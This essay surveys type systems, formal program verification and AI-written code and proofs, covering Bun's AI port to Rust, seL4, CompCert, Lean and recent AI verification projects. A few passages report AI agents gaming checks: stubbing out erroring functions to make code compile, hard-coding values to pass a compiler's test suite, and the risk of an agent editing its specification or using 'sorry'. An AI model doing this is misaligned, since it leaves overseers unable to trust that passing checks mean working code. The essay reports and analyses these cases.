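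The popularity figures are at least consistent with this. In August 2025 TypeScript overtook Python and JavaScript to become the most used language on GitHub, according to the company's annual report, *Octoverse* (2025). It had 2.63 million contributors, 66 per cent more than a year earlier, but led Python by only about 42,000 (Linuxiac, *TypeScript Overtakes Python to Become GitHub’s #1 Programming Language in 2025*, 2025). TypeScript and Python are also the top two languages in the 2026 edition, according to @IT's summary, *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026). Over the year to September 2026, TypeScript gained 3.62 million monthly contributors and Python 3.23 million. Rust grew fastest in percentage terms, doubling its number of monthly contributors.

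JetBrains, which makes programming tools, found a different order when it asked 28,945 developers in mid-2026 which languages they used. Python came first with 65 per cent, ahead of JavaScript with 59 per cent, and TypeScript was fifth, according to @IT's *「JavaScriptを抜いた」 10年かけて首位になった言語は？* (2026). GitHub counts people who contribute code on its site, whereas the survey also covers people who write a little Python for their own analyses.

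The best evidence for an effect of AI comes from comparing projects with and without signs of AI agents. Among GitHub projects created in 2026, TypeScript was the main language in 35 per cent of those with such signs and 24 per cent of those without, @IT reports. The gap was almost the same among older projects, at 27 and 17 per cent, even though developers chose the language of many of them before agents were in common use. Much of the gap may therefore arise because people who write web applications, where TypeScript was already common, also use agents more.

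AI involvement does not follow typing closely either. GitHub detected it in about 40 to 44 per cent of accepted changes in TypeScript, Python and Rust, but only 21 to 34 per cent in Java, C# and C++, which all check types before a program runs. In Python this check is optional. GitHub notes that popular web frameworks now set up new projects in TypeScript by default, so many developers use it without choosing it for its types. AI can also lead to typed code more directly, because when the user names no language, agents pick from a narrower range than people do and pick TypeScript most often. The figures do not show whether this is because of its types or because it was common in the models' training code.

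### Applying types while a model writes

A type checker can also limit what a language model writes in the first place. The model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler et al., 2025) presents a system that, before each token is chosen, removes any token that would make a type error unavoidable.

Suppose a TypeScript program has a variable called name, which is a piece of text, and the model has so far written:

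```
const n: number = name
```

A semicolon would end the statement with text where the program needs a number, so the system removes it from the choices. The system keeps ".length", because the length of a text is a number. It also keeps ".toUpperCase()", which returns text, because the model could still add ".length" after that. To decide such cases, the system searches the types that an expression could reach if the model added properties, function calls or operators.

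The researchers tested the method on two standard sets of short programming problems, using several openly available models. The method cut compilation errors by more than half, while checking grammar alone could remove less than a tenth of them. But the share of newly written functions that passed their tests rose by only a few per cent, because most of the models' programs already compiled without help and a program that compiles may still give wrong results.

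The method needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide in full. An agent can get much of the same benefit by running an ordinary type checker on its finished code and correcting the errors.

### Porting Bun to Rust

The largest published example of this approach is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and TypeScript. Jarred Sumner wrote Bun in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand, and Bun had memory leaks and use-after-free errors. In May 2026 he had AI agents translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the Claude model he used, so he has an interest in reporting success.

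Sumner first worked out with Claude how to express each common Zig pattern in Rust, and had agents propose how long each piece of data should remain valid. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. For each file, one wrote the Rust, two looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. When the team first compiled the whole program, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. They then worked through the failures in Bun's existing test suite, which contains more than a million checks. Because the tests are in TypeScript, they could run against both the Zig and Rust versions. The work would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

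The type checker alone could not have guided the port. When the agents were told to make everything compile, they at first replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders, which removed the functions' behaviour as well as the errors. The reviewing agents also caught faults in code that compiled. In one case, Rust would have freed memory that a C library was still using, because the compiler cannot check what the library does with the address.

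By July, Sumner had counted 19 regressions, meaning things that worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside an "assert", while Rust's "debug_assert!" removes that code from released versions. One such line passed type checking in both languages, but it also added a file to a list, so the file was missing from the list in released versions and live reloading sometimes broke.

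In mid-May a user reported a more serious problem. abhay-byte's *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) recounts that one function, marked as safe, could leave a program with a reference to memory it had already released. LWN explains that Rust's guarantees hold only if no safe call can make unsafe code misbehave, and this function broke that condition. The proposed fix was to mark it as unsafe, which makes its callers responsible for using it correctly. The blogger wiggels-dev points out that Miri, a tool that runs Rust code and checks for such violations, found the fault, whereas Zig would have corrupted memory silently. The blogger adds that Bun's tests had not revealed it, despite their high pass rate.

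Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which AI produced a week after the merge, counted 13,365 places with unsafe code. In July Sumner put the unsafe code at about 27,000 of 780,000 lines, a proportion close to Android's, and expected the amount to shrink.

The new version also fixed 128 bugs that users could reproduce in the old one. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, Bun's memory use reached 6,745 MB before the port and 609 MB after it. But the team improved its tools for finding leaks during the same period, so Rust does not account for the whole reduction. Rust reduces leaks because its compiler inserts the clean-up code that Zig programmers have to write wherever it is needed, but its type system does not forbid them. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026), which supports the port, notes that nobody tested restructuring the Zig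 code instead.

Prisma, a company that ran the new version in production, found that the compiler flagged real problems and that the code was easier to contribute to, but it wanted the unsafe parts audited. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen complained of repeated delays, more than 5,000 open proposals for changes, and a month in which one bot made 15,800 commits. The stable release came out on 20 August (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026, *Bun 1.4*), six weeks after the date Sumner had first announced.

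Sumner says that until very recently a project like Bun could not realistically change its language once it had chosen one. If ports of this kind become routine, AI could spread stricter type systems through existing software as well as new projects. Bun was an unusually good candidate, though, because few projects have a test suite that is both as thorough and independent of the program's language.

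### Where ordinary types do not help

Machine learning runs mainly on Python. GitHub's *What the fastest-growing tools reveal about how software is being built* (2025) counts 582,000 AI projects in Python, against 86,000 in TypeScript. Python's libraries for data and neural networks matter more to these developers than checking types before the code runs. 平田 reports that Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, told GitHub that the language's optional types are good enough and that there is no need to rush changes for AI. He thinks a bigger problem is that few tutorials teach type annotations, so language models have seen too few examples.

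Python ignores type annotations when it runs a program, so they catch errors only if developers run a separate checker. Rak-amnouykit and colleagues (2020), in *Python 3 Types in the Wild*, ran two checkers on public projects with annotations and found that the code rarely passed either one. Some of the complaints were false alarms, but many pointed to real errors. Similarly, many tools run TypeScript programs by deleting the types without checking them. Bun was one of these until October 2026, when it gained a checker. Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, reports that the new checker takes 1.75 seconds to check the 10,947 files of the editor VS Code, compared with 12.58 seconds for the standard checker at its default settings. At that speed, a developer or an agent can check a whole project after every change.

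The benefit of ordinary type checking therefore depends heavily on the kind of error. In code that Rust's compiler fully checks, types and run-time checks together have made memory corruption very rare. Types can also rule out mismatched and missing values if the language treats a missing value as a separate type, the annotations are complete and someone runs the checker. In JavaScript, such checking would have prevented about one in seven of the bugs that reached public code.

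Most of the remaining bugs involve values that have the right type but are wrong for the purpose. The payment fault in Karpathy's menu application came from comparing a payment email address with a login email address, which a type checker would accept because both were text. If a programmer had given the two kinds of address separate types, the checker would have rejected the comparison, but as with a specification, someone would first have had to foresee the problem.

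## How a program is proved correct

To exclude a value that has the right type but is wrong, somebody has to state which values are right and prove that the program always produces one of them. The usual method is based on Hoare logic, which Tony Hoare published in 1969. A programmer attaches statements to points in a program and proves that each one is true whenever the program reaches that point. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 32 verified systems in real use and found that Hoare logic was their most common theoretical basis.

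Its basic statement has this form:

{P} S {Q}

If the precondition P holds before the program S runs, and S finishes, then the postcondition Q holds afterwards.

### A proof of binary search

Binary search finds an item in an ordered list by looking at the middle item and discarding the half that cannot contain the one it wants:

```
low = 0
high = n − 1
while low ≤ high:
    mid = (low + high) / 2
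    if a[mid] < key: low = mid + 1
    else if a[mid] > key: high = mid − 1
    else: return mid
return "not found"
```

The list a has n items at positions 0 to n − 1, and the division rounds down. To find 23 in the list 4, 8, 15, 16, 23, 42, the program looks first at position 2, which holds 15. It then sets low to 3, looks at position 4 and finds 23.

The precondition is that a is in ascending order. The postcondition is that if the program returns a position m, then a[m] = key, and if it returns "not found", no item in a equals key.

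Nobody knows in advance how many times the loop will run, so the proof needs a statement that is true before every pass, called a loop invariant. Here it is that 0 ≤ low and high ≤ n − 1, that every item before position low is less than key, and that every item after position high is greater than key. The proof then has four parts:

1. The invariant holds at the start. No items come before position 0 or after position n − 1, so there is nothing to check.
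2. Each pass preserves it. Since low ≤ high, the midpoint satisfies low ≤ mid ≤ high, so a[mid] exists. If a[mid] < key, every item up to mid is also less than key, because the list is in order, and the program can set low to mid + 1. The case a[mid] > key works the same way from the other end. Otherwise a[mid] equals key, and the program returns a correct position.
3. The invariant gives the right answer at the end. The loop runs out only when low > high. Every position is then before low or after high, so no item equals key and "not found" is correct.
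4. The loop ends. This needs a termination measure, a whole number that never falls below zero and shrinks on every pass. Here it is high − low + 1, the number of positions left to search, because each pass removes at least the position mid.

The argument covers lists of every length. The hard part is usually finding the invariant.

### The midpoint bug

Jon Bentley proved a program like this one correct in his book *Programming Pearls* and tested it. Two decades later, Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that Bentley's program had a bug. Bloch had written the same bug into Java's standard library, where it stayed for about nine years until it broke somebody's program.

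The fault lies in the claim that low ≤ mid ≤ high. This is true for whole numbers, but Java stores low and high in 32 bits, which can hold nothing above 2,147,483,647. A larger sum wraps round to a negative number, as if the computer had subtracted 2³², or 4,294,967,296. The invariant allows low to be 1,500,000,000 and high to be 2,000,000,000, which gives:

1,500,000,000 + 2,000,000,000 − 4,294,967,296 = −794,967,296

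Half of that is −397,483,648, and no list has an item at that position. Java stops the program with an error, while in C the result is unpredictable. With a list of 2,000,000,001 items, the fault can appear on the second pass. The first midpoint is 1,000,000,000, and if the target is above it, the program next adds 1,000,000,001 to 2,000,000,000. Bloch writes that such lists were inconceivable when Bentley wrote but common at Google by 2006.

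A proof about 32-bit numbers has to show that the result of every addition fits. For the midpoint, this obligation is:

0 ≤ low ≤ high ≤ n − 1 ⇒ low + high ≤ 2,147,483,647

It fails when n is large. Bloch fixes this by writing mid = low + (high − low) / 2. Since 0 ≤ low ≤ high, the difference lies between 0 and high, so it fits. Adding half of it to low gives at most high, which also fits. In the example, mid is now 1,750,000,000. Again low ≤ mid ≤ high, and the rest of the proof still holds. A programmer could instead keep the old line and add n ≤ 1,073,741,824 to the precondition. The proof would then be valid, but users would have to keep their lists within that limit.

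Bloch concludes that programmers must test a program even after proving it correct. But an ordinary test would have revealed this fault only with a list of about a billion items. A proof based on the machine's actual arithmetic would have revealed it without running the program. Hackage's *Documentation.SBV.Examples.BitPrecise.BrokenSearch* gives the old midpoint formula to an automatic solver, which reports the overflow.

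### Solvers and proof assistants

Larger programs produce thousands of such obligations, so people prove them with tools. Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, takes a program together with its preconditions, postconditions and invariants. It works out the obligations and passes them to an automatic solver called Z3, which looks for values that would make one false. For the old midpoint, a solver would look for numbers that satisfy:

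0 ≤ low ≤ high ≤ 2,147,483,646 and low + high > 2,147,483,647

One solution, low = high = 2,000,000,000, gives the programmer a counterexample. No such numbers exist for the repaired line, and a solver can prove this by logical reasoning, without trying every possible value. Lucio (2017) argues in *A Tutorial on Using Dafny to Construct Verified Software* that tools like this make verification practical for more than critical software.

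A solver can fail to verify a correct program if the invariant is too weak or the solver runs out of time. Huang and colleagues describe the work on Ironclad Apps, a set of secure server programs that researchers verified down to the machine instructions. Z3 was slow and unstable on formulas that multiply unknown numbers, and small changes to the code often made proofs fail unpredictably. Dafny's integers, like those in Bentley's proof, had no upper limit, but nearly all the Ironclad code used integers that did. The researchers had to write many more annotations than they expected.

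In a proof assistant such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle or Lean, a person directs the proof. *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification with Proof Assistants* (Bayazıt, Li and Si, 2025) shows how Rocq proves that n + 0 = n for every whole number n from 0 upwards. The user gives the command "induction", and Rocq produces two goals. The first is 0 + 0 = 0, which Rocq proves by calculation. In the second, the user may assume that k + 0 = k and must show that (k + 1) + 0 = k + 1. Rocq's definition of addition turns the left side into (k + 0) + 1, and replacing k + 0 with k completes the proof.

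Interactive proof takes much more labour than using a solver, but a person can prove statements that no solver can settle. Many projects use both. For the flight control software of the Eurofighter Typhoon, an automatic prover proved 95 to 98 per cent of the proof obligations, and people proved the rest interactively.

Users give a proof assistant commands called tactics, which can be complicated programs with bugs. A buggy tactic cannot make a false theorem pass, because tactics only construct a proof, and a small part of the proof assistant called the kernel checks every step against a short list of logical rules. It therefore doesn't matter whether an expert, a student or an AI model wrote the proof. In Rocq the kernel is a type checker, because a proof is a program and the theorem is its type. A reader has to trust the kernel and examine only the theorem, its definitions and any axioms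 it uses. The user of a solver normally has to trust a much larger program.

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold in practice but is not itself proved. Besides the kernel, it usually includes the specification, the compiler, the hardware and any unverified code the program uses.

### seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, used Isabelle to prove that its C code meets its specification, which as far as they knew was a first for a complete general-purpose kernel.

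The team described the kernel at three levels: an abstract specification of what each operation does, a detailed design, and the C code. The proof shows that each level refines the one above, meaning it does nothing the higher level forbids. For example, the specification might describe the programs waiting to run as a simple list, while the C code stores them as a chain of records, each pointing to the next and the previous one. The two match if the chain contains the same programs in the same order. The team had to prove that if the two match before the C code takes a step, the specification allows a step after which they match again.

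Most of the work went into proving invariants, such as the requirement that every backward pointer in the chain leads to the right record. Any other part of the kernel could break this invariant by writing to the wrong place, so the team had to prove that every operation preserves it. The team proved more than 150 invariants, many of them interrelated, and this took 80 per cent of the effort in the first of the two refinement steps.

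Kleppmann cites seL4 as evidence that proof took a lot of work, with 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for each line of C. The totals match the 2009 paper, but they overstate the work that went into the proof itself. Nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and the 200,000 lines include libraries and generated proofs. The two refinement proofs came to about 165,000 lines. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, they covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C, leaving out the code that starts the kernel. On these figures, each verified line needed about 22 lines of proof and a third of a person-day, assuming 220 working days a year.

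Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar kernel would take 8 person-years, 6 of them for the proof. Building one conventionally would take about 4. Proof compares better with high-level security certification, which by an industry rule of thumb would have cost $87 million for code of this size. NICTA (2009), the institute where the team worked, put the cost of the whole project at $6 million.

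Testing and early use had found 16 defects in the C code before verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144. Many were simple, such as typing errors or misreadings of the design, but a large number could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. For example, the interrupt controller returns 255 to signal that no interrupt is active, but in one place the code checked for zero. Verifying the design had already led to about 500 changes in the two higher levels, around half of them to fix bugs. The finished proof establishes that the kernel never crashes, enters an infinite loop or follows a null pointer, even if the programs running on it are malicious.

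The proof assumed that the compiler, about 600 lines of assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that the team later proved that the kernel's binary code matches the C code, so they no longer had to assume the compiler was correct.

Changes to the kernel also require changes to the proof. One simple new operation took a day to write and less than a week to prove. But a new way for programs to reply to messages, which changed less than 5 per cent of the code, broke many invariants and took about a person-year.

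### CompCert

Compilers contain bugs too, and if a compiler mistranslates a program, a proof about the source code may not hold for the compiled program. Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote and verified CompCert, a C compiler, in Rocq, which took about 6 person-years according to Huang and colleagues. Its main theorem is that if the source program has a defined meaning and CompCert compiles it, the compiled program does only what the source program allows.

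In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues published a study that tested this claim by comparing C compilers built in different ways. They wrote a tool that generates random C programs, compiled each program with several compilers, and compared the results. If two results differ, at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes crashed or silently produced wrong code.

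CompCert was among the compilers tested, but its wrong-code bugs were in the unverified parts. Random testing cannot show that no bugs remain, but six years of computer time revealed no wrong-code bug in the verified parts, while the same method found such bugs at the same stage of compilation in all the other compilers.

Few verified programs use this result. Huang and colleagues note that some projects compile their verified code with GCC, an ordinary compiler, because it produces faster programs.

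### Where verified systems failed

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs in three research prototypes: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each lets several computers keep copies of the same data in agreement even when messages are lost or machines crash. The researchers read the code and tested it while duplicating network messages and causing disk errors.

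The researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, two were in specifications, and three were in the verification tools. Two of the tool bugs could make the tools accept incorrect programs. In more than eight months of work, the researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols, although many known bugs in mature unverified systems are protocol bugs.

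Most of the failures came from false assumptions about the surrounding system. When Verdi replaced a saved copy of its data, it deleted the old copy before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. Chapar's algorithm needs a reliable network, but the program sent messages by a method that can deliver the same one twice, so an old update could overwrite a newer one. Code generated from a verified Verdi function also crashed after one machine had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, because the function called itself too many times and ran out of memory. The proof did not cover memory limits, just as Bentley's did not cover limits on the size of a number.

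In a mailing-list reply, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected to the study's comparison with unverified systems. He wrote that a fair comparison would give other techniques the same resources and see which produced the most reliable software. The study did not attempt this, so it cannot show that proof was the best use of the effort.

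In the larger survey, the developers of 22 of the 32 systems also had to rely on some unverified element. One of these systems was CoCon, a website for managing submissions to academic conferences. Its developers had proved that users could not learn confidential information, but during its second conference, a bug in the unverified web interface made privacy violations possible.

Huang and colleagues also found that proof can catch faults that other methods miss. A doctoral student spent two weeks verifying the emergency software of a Dutch road tunnel that was already in use, and found a serious fault that tests and code reviews had missed. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that successes are more likely to be published than failures. Seven teams said that their technology would be hard for an average developer to use, and 14 reported performance problems. The projects started at a roughly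 constant rate from 2005 to 2021, which suggests that verification was spreading steadily but not accelerating before AI models began writing proofs.

### The specification gap

A proof can cover all the code and still miss something people wanted if the specification leaves it out. The specification for sorting needed a second condition, that every value occurs as often in the output as in the input, to rule out a program that always returns an empty list. The postcondition for binary search is also incomplete. A program could overwrite every item in the list with a number other than key and return "not found", which would then be true. The specification also has to require that the list stays unchanged.

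Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, distinguishes four levels of describing a system: the properties that should always or never be true, the specification of what the system does, the implementation that does it, and reality, which is what people care about. He sees a substantial difficulty in each step from one level to the next. A correctness proof connects the specification to the implementation, and the other two steps need different evidence.

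IronFleet's specification did not require the program to carry out each request at most once, a property that most users would expect. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and a program that carried out both copies might take a payment twice. IronFleet's code detected duplicates, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled the detection by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and had not set out to prove this property.

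The bugs in Verdi and Chapar, like the midpoint bug, occurred where the proofs assumed a network, disk or number that behaved differently from the real one.

People can look for gaps in a specification in several ways. Independent reviewers found three bugs in one part of the Ironclad specification and two in another. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that deliberately breaks a program and checks whether verification then fails, as it should. Researchers can also prove that the specification itself has a desired property. This is easier if the specification is much simpler than the program, and seL4's abstract specification is about a third the size of its C code. Hatfield-Dodds's testing library, Hypothesis, tests programs without a specification, against properties that developers write down.

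### Two old objections

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that program verification was bound to fail. They said mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, teach it, simplify it and use the result, and that nobody would do this for the long, tedious proofs that programs need. They also doubted that thousands of unreadable lines of computer output ending in "verified" would convince anyone.

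Proof kernels answer most of this objection, because nobody has to read all of a proof to trust it. seL4's proof would fill about 3,500 printed pages. A social process still takes place, but people mainly discuss the specification, which is short, and examine the kernel, which many of them also use for thousands of unrelated proofs. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, answers the objection with the example of CompCert, which increased people's confidence in both the compiler and the programs it compiled.

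They also argued that the step from people's informal needs to a formal specification cannot itself be a formal proof, and this argument still holds. The developers of the software that controls driverless shuttles at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris put much effort into checking their specification against requirements in ordinary language. According to Huang and colleagues, the developers found mistakes and still were not completely sure that the specification was right.

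The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in 1988. A proof can establish facts about an algorithm, which is abstract, but a running program is a physical process. Fetzer held that no proof could guarantee what a physical process will do, because that is an empirical question. He was disputing the idea that programs are "just mathematics in the end", as Klein later put it in *Correct OS kernel?*.

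Many computer scientists replied that nobody in the field claimed otherwise. A correctness proof shows only that the program meets its specification if the machine behaves as the model assumes. Klein and colleagues likewise wrote in 2009 that verification "can never be absolute".

Machine checking does not weaken Fetzer's point, but researchers have made it matter less by proving more of the layers beneath a program. CompCert does this for the compiler, and a German project called Verisoft set out to verify everything from the applications down to the processor design. Even a complete proof could not establish that a particular chip matches its design or is free of manufacturing faults, so people still have to test the hardware. The seL4 team also used ordinary tests for a few instructions that control the processor's memory caches, because the team's mathematical model of the machine left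 them out.

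## Proofs written by AI models

The seL4 team spent about a third of a person-day proving each line of C, and effort on this scale kept formal verification rare. AI models can now write most of the text of such proofs, with a proof checker to catch their mistakes.

### The loop between model and checker

The model starts from a specification and proposes a program, a proof, or both. The checker either accepts the proof or returns error messages and open goals, which are statements that still lack a proof. The model reads these, changes its work and submits it again. The loop ends when no goals remain or the budget runs out.

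Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, give a small function that can illustrate the loop. It comes, in simplified form, from encryption software, and finds the remainder after dividing a number x by 3,329 without carrying out a general division:

```
quotient = (x × R) / 2³²       (rounded down)
result = x − quotient × 3329
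```

R is 2³² / 3,329 rounded up, which is 1,290,168. A computer can divide by 2³² by dropping the last 32 binary digits. The specification is that for every x below 2 × 3,329, the function finishes without an arithmetic error and returns the correct remainder. For x = 5,000, x × R / 2³² is about 1.5, so the quotient is 1 and the remainder is 1,671.

Suppose a model writes this function but rounds R down, to 1,290,167. Lean steps through the code and leaves three goals to prove: the second multiplication does not overflow, the subtraction does not go below zero, and the result is the remainder. The model can prove the first two but not the third. When x is 3,329, x × R is just below 2³², so the quotient is 0 and the function returns 3,329 instead of 0. This is the only failing input among the 6,658 that the specification allows, and a few hundred random tests would probably miss it. The unproved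 goal gives the model a reason to look for such an input and correct the constant. With R rounded up, Lean's automatic tactics prove all three goals.

Larger systems divide the work among several agents. *Maestro* (2026) describes a system in which a "coder" agent writes the program and leaves the proof to other agents. Its instructions forbid it to change the specification or the theorem, because it could make its task trivial by editing them. They also forbid the word "sorry", which makes Lean provisionally accept a statement without a proof.

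### Why an unreliable prover can give a reliable result

Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 60 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.954

Failed proof attempts take time and money but do no other harm, because the checker rejects them. If the theorem is false, a sound checker will reject every attempt.

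Repeated attempts are riskier when the check is imperfect. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct program and 1 per cent of the wrong ones. If 5 per cent of a model's programs are correct, then out of 10,000 programs, 500 correct ones pass and so do 95 of the 9,500 wrong ones. About 16 per cent of the accepted programs are wrong, and making more attempts does not lower that share. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says that a C compiler Anthropic built with AI agents contains fixed values put there to satisfy the test suite.

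In practice, attempts at a proof are not independent, and a success rate of 5 per cent may be an average over very different theorems. If a model proves a tenth of the theorems in half its attempts and never proves the others, its average is 5 per cent, but with 60 attempts at each theorem it will prove only about a tenth of them. Feedback from the checker helps with the others, because the model can use it to build on a partly successful attempt or split a hard theorem into easier ones.

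Success rates on single functions were often low in 2025. On Verina, a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean released that year, the best general-purpose model tested produced a valid proof for 3.6 per cent of the tasks with one attempt at each. In Vericoding, a larger benchmark from the same year, models received a formal specification and had to write a program with a proof. They succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27 per cent in Lean. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and the projects of 2026 went well beyond single functions.

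The argument also depends on the checker being right. Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in two of them. Mathematicians now rely heavily on the checker. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, found with Claude's help. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. The next day the Lean Focused Research Organisation (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, said it had run the checker and had "full confidence" in the proof.

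In *AI for Software Engineering: From Probable to Provable* (2025), Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, proposes combining the creativity of AI with formal specifications and proof tools, so that programs are provably correct rather than just probably correct. He sees two obstacles to leaving programming to AI. The first is that people find it hard to state what they want. Writing a prompt is a form of requirements engineering, which has always been among the hardest parts of building software. The second is that models hallucinate, whereas a program is useful only if it is correct or very close to it.

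The checker deals well with the second obstacle but cannot close the specification gap, so it helps less with the first.

### How close the proofs come to the software people use

AI agents have now worked on proofs about new versions of programs, source code that engineers already maintain, and the machine code that processors run.

In early 2026 Kim Morrison, an engineer at Lean FRO, had Claude convert zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean. De Moura reports that Claude first wrote a readable Lean version, which passed the library's existing tests. It then proved this theorem:

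decompress(compress(data, level)) = data, for all data smaller than 1 GiB

"Level" is how much work the program does to make the data smaller. The size limit has no practical purpose. Claude had bounded the number of steps in its proof, and the limit ensured that this bound was large enough.

The theorem is useful but incomplete as a specification. Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. The tests therefore provide most of the evidence that the Lean version follows the zlib format, which other programs need in order to read its files. The proof also does not cover the C library that most products contain.

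Ho and colleagues worked on code that was already in use in SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows, which Microsoft is gradually moving from C to Rust. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean. If a Rust function changes a value in memory, the Lean version returns the new value instead. This translation is possible because Rust's ownership rules prevent any other part of the program from using the old value at the same time. The proofs therefore do not have to keep track of memory, a task that had made earlier verification of C laborious.

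The proofs establish that the code meets the published standards and never stops with a run-time error. The team verified code that Microsoft had already deployed, including an implementation of ML-KEM, a key-agreement method meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. While verifying this code, they found minor flaws. They also wrote and verified new implementations of other algorithms, but do not claim that these are ready for production.

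In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that it had used a system called AlphaProof Code to produce proofs about the machine code of a program that uses libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that encrypts messages in Signal. Because the proofs are about machine code, readers don't have to trust the compiler, but they do have to trust the team's description, written in Lean, of how the processor carries out each instruction.

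Google DeepMind's team used AlphaProof Code to verify a small command-line program, linked with libsignal, that sets up sessions between two people and exchanges their messages, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). The proofs leave out key generation. Clubic's *Et si l'IA pouvait prouver qu'un logiciel est sécurisé ?* adds that they do not cover group chats or the use of several devices, and that the team did not examine WhatsApp. Some press accounts claimed more than the team proved. The headline of ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) credits the system with proving that the encryption of both Signal and WhatsApp works.

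Within that scope, the properties matter to users. An attacker cannot read or forge messages, and someone who temporarily obtains a device's keys cannot use them to read earlier messages, or later ones once the protocol has recovered. Most of these results apply to attackers with ordinary computers and assume that the basic cryptographic functions are secure. Clubic notes that the team did not check the code of some of those functions. A separate symbolic proof covers the secrecy of the initial exchange against a future quantum computer. It assumes that encryption is perfect, so nobody can learn anything from a coded message without the key.

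The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* divides these into just over 1.2 million lines about the protocol and 5.3 million connecting it to the machine code. Lean checks the proofs, but they only prove what they appear to if about 26,000 further lines, containing the security specifications and the description of the processor, are correct. The whole project took four weeks, and one person reading those 26,000 lines at 100 lines an hour would need 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks.

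### Time, cost and the human share

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) gives the best-documented record of the time and money an AI-written proof takes. The paper's system, CryptoProver, runs a coding agent in a loop with Verus, which uses the solver Z3. It was applied to curve25519-dalek, a Rust library that Signal uses for the arithmetic behind encryption keys. Three people had already verified the library in five months of focused work. CryptoProver produced a new proof in 11.4 hours, at a recorded cost of $466.99.

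The two efforts had different starting points. Sun and colleagues gave the agent the precondition and postcondition of each public function, along with a trusted library of definitions and arithmetic facts. The agent had to find the intermediate statements and prove them. The comparison also leaves out the time and money spent developing CryptoProver, including 52.2 hours and $1,452 for an earlier campaign on the same library.

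The agent could not open the existing proof, though a model may remember public code from its training. Sun and colleagues also report that CryptoProver verified a Rust implementation of the cipher ChaCha20, which is useful evidence because nobody had verified that implementation before, so there was no earlier proof of it to remember. People wrote the ChaCha20 specification from the published standard, and the proof covers only the portable version of the code, not the faster versions for particular processors.

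De Moura argues that solvers like Z3 suit AI poorly because they report only success or failure, which teaches a model nothing. CryptoProver's success suggests that he overstates the problem. An agent can split a failed proof into smaller statements and run the solver on each to find where the difficulty lies.

| Project | What the agents proved | Size | Time | Cost | People's part | Taken as given |
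|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zlib (de Moura) | Decompression restores the original data | Not published | Not published | Not published | "Minimal" guidance | Data under 1 GiB; a Lean version, not the C library |
| SymCrypt (Ho and colleagues) | Code meets the standards and never stops with a run-time error | 16,700 lines of Rust; about 5,100 theorems and 125,000 lines of proof | About a week of agent work and a few days of review for each new algorithm | A few dollars per line of Rust | Reviewed specifications and main theorems; improved the tools | Rust compiler, translation into Lean, models of special processor instructions |
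| curve25519-dalek (Sun and colleagues) | Code meets the contracts of its public functions | 1,178 open obligations in the earlier campaign; 2,031 successful checks in the final run | 11.4 hours | $466.99 | Supplied contracts and trusted library; built the safeguards | Contracts, trusted library, Verus and its solver |
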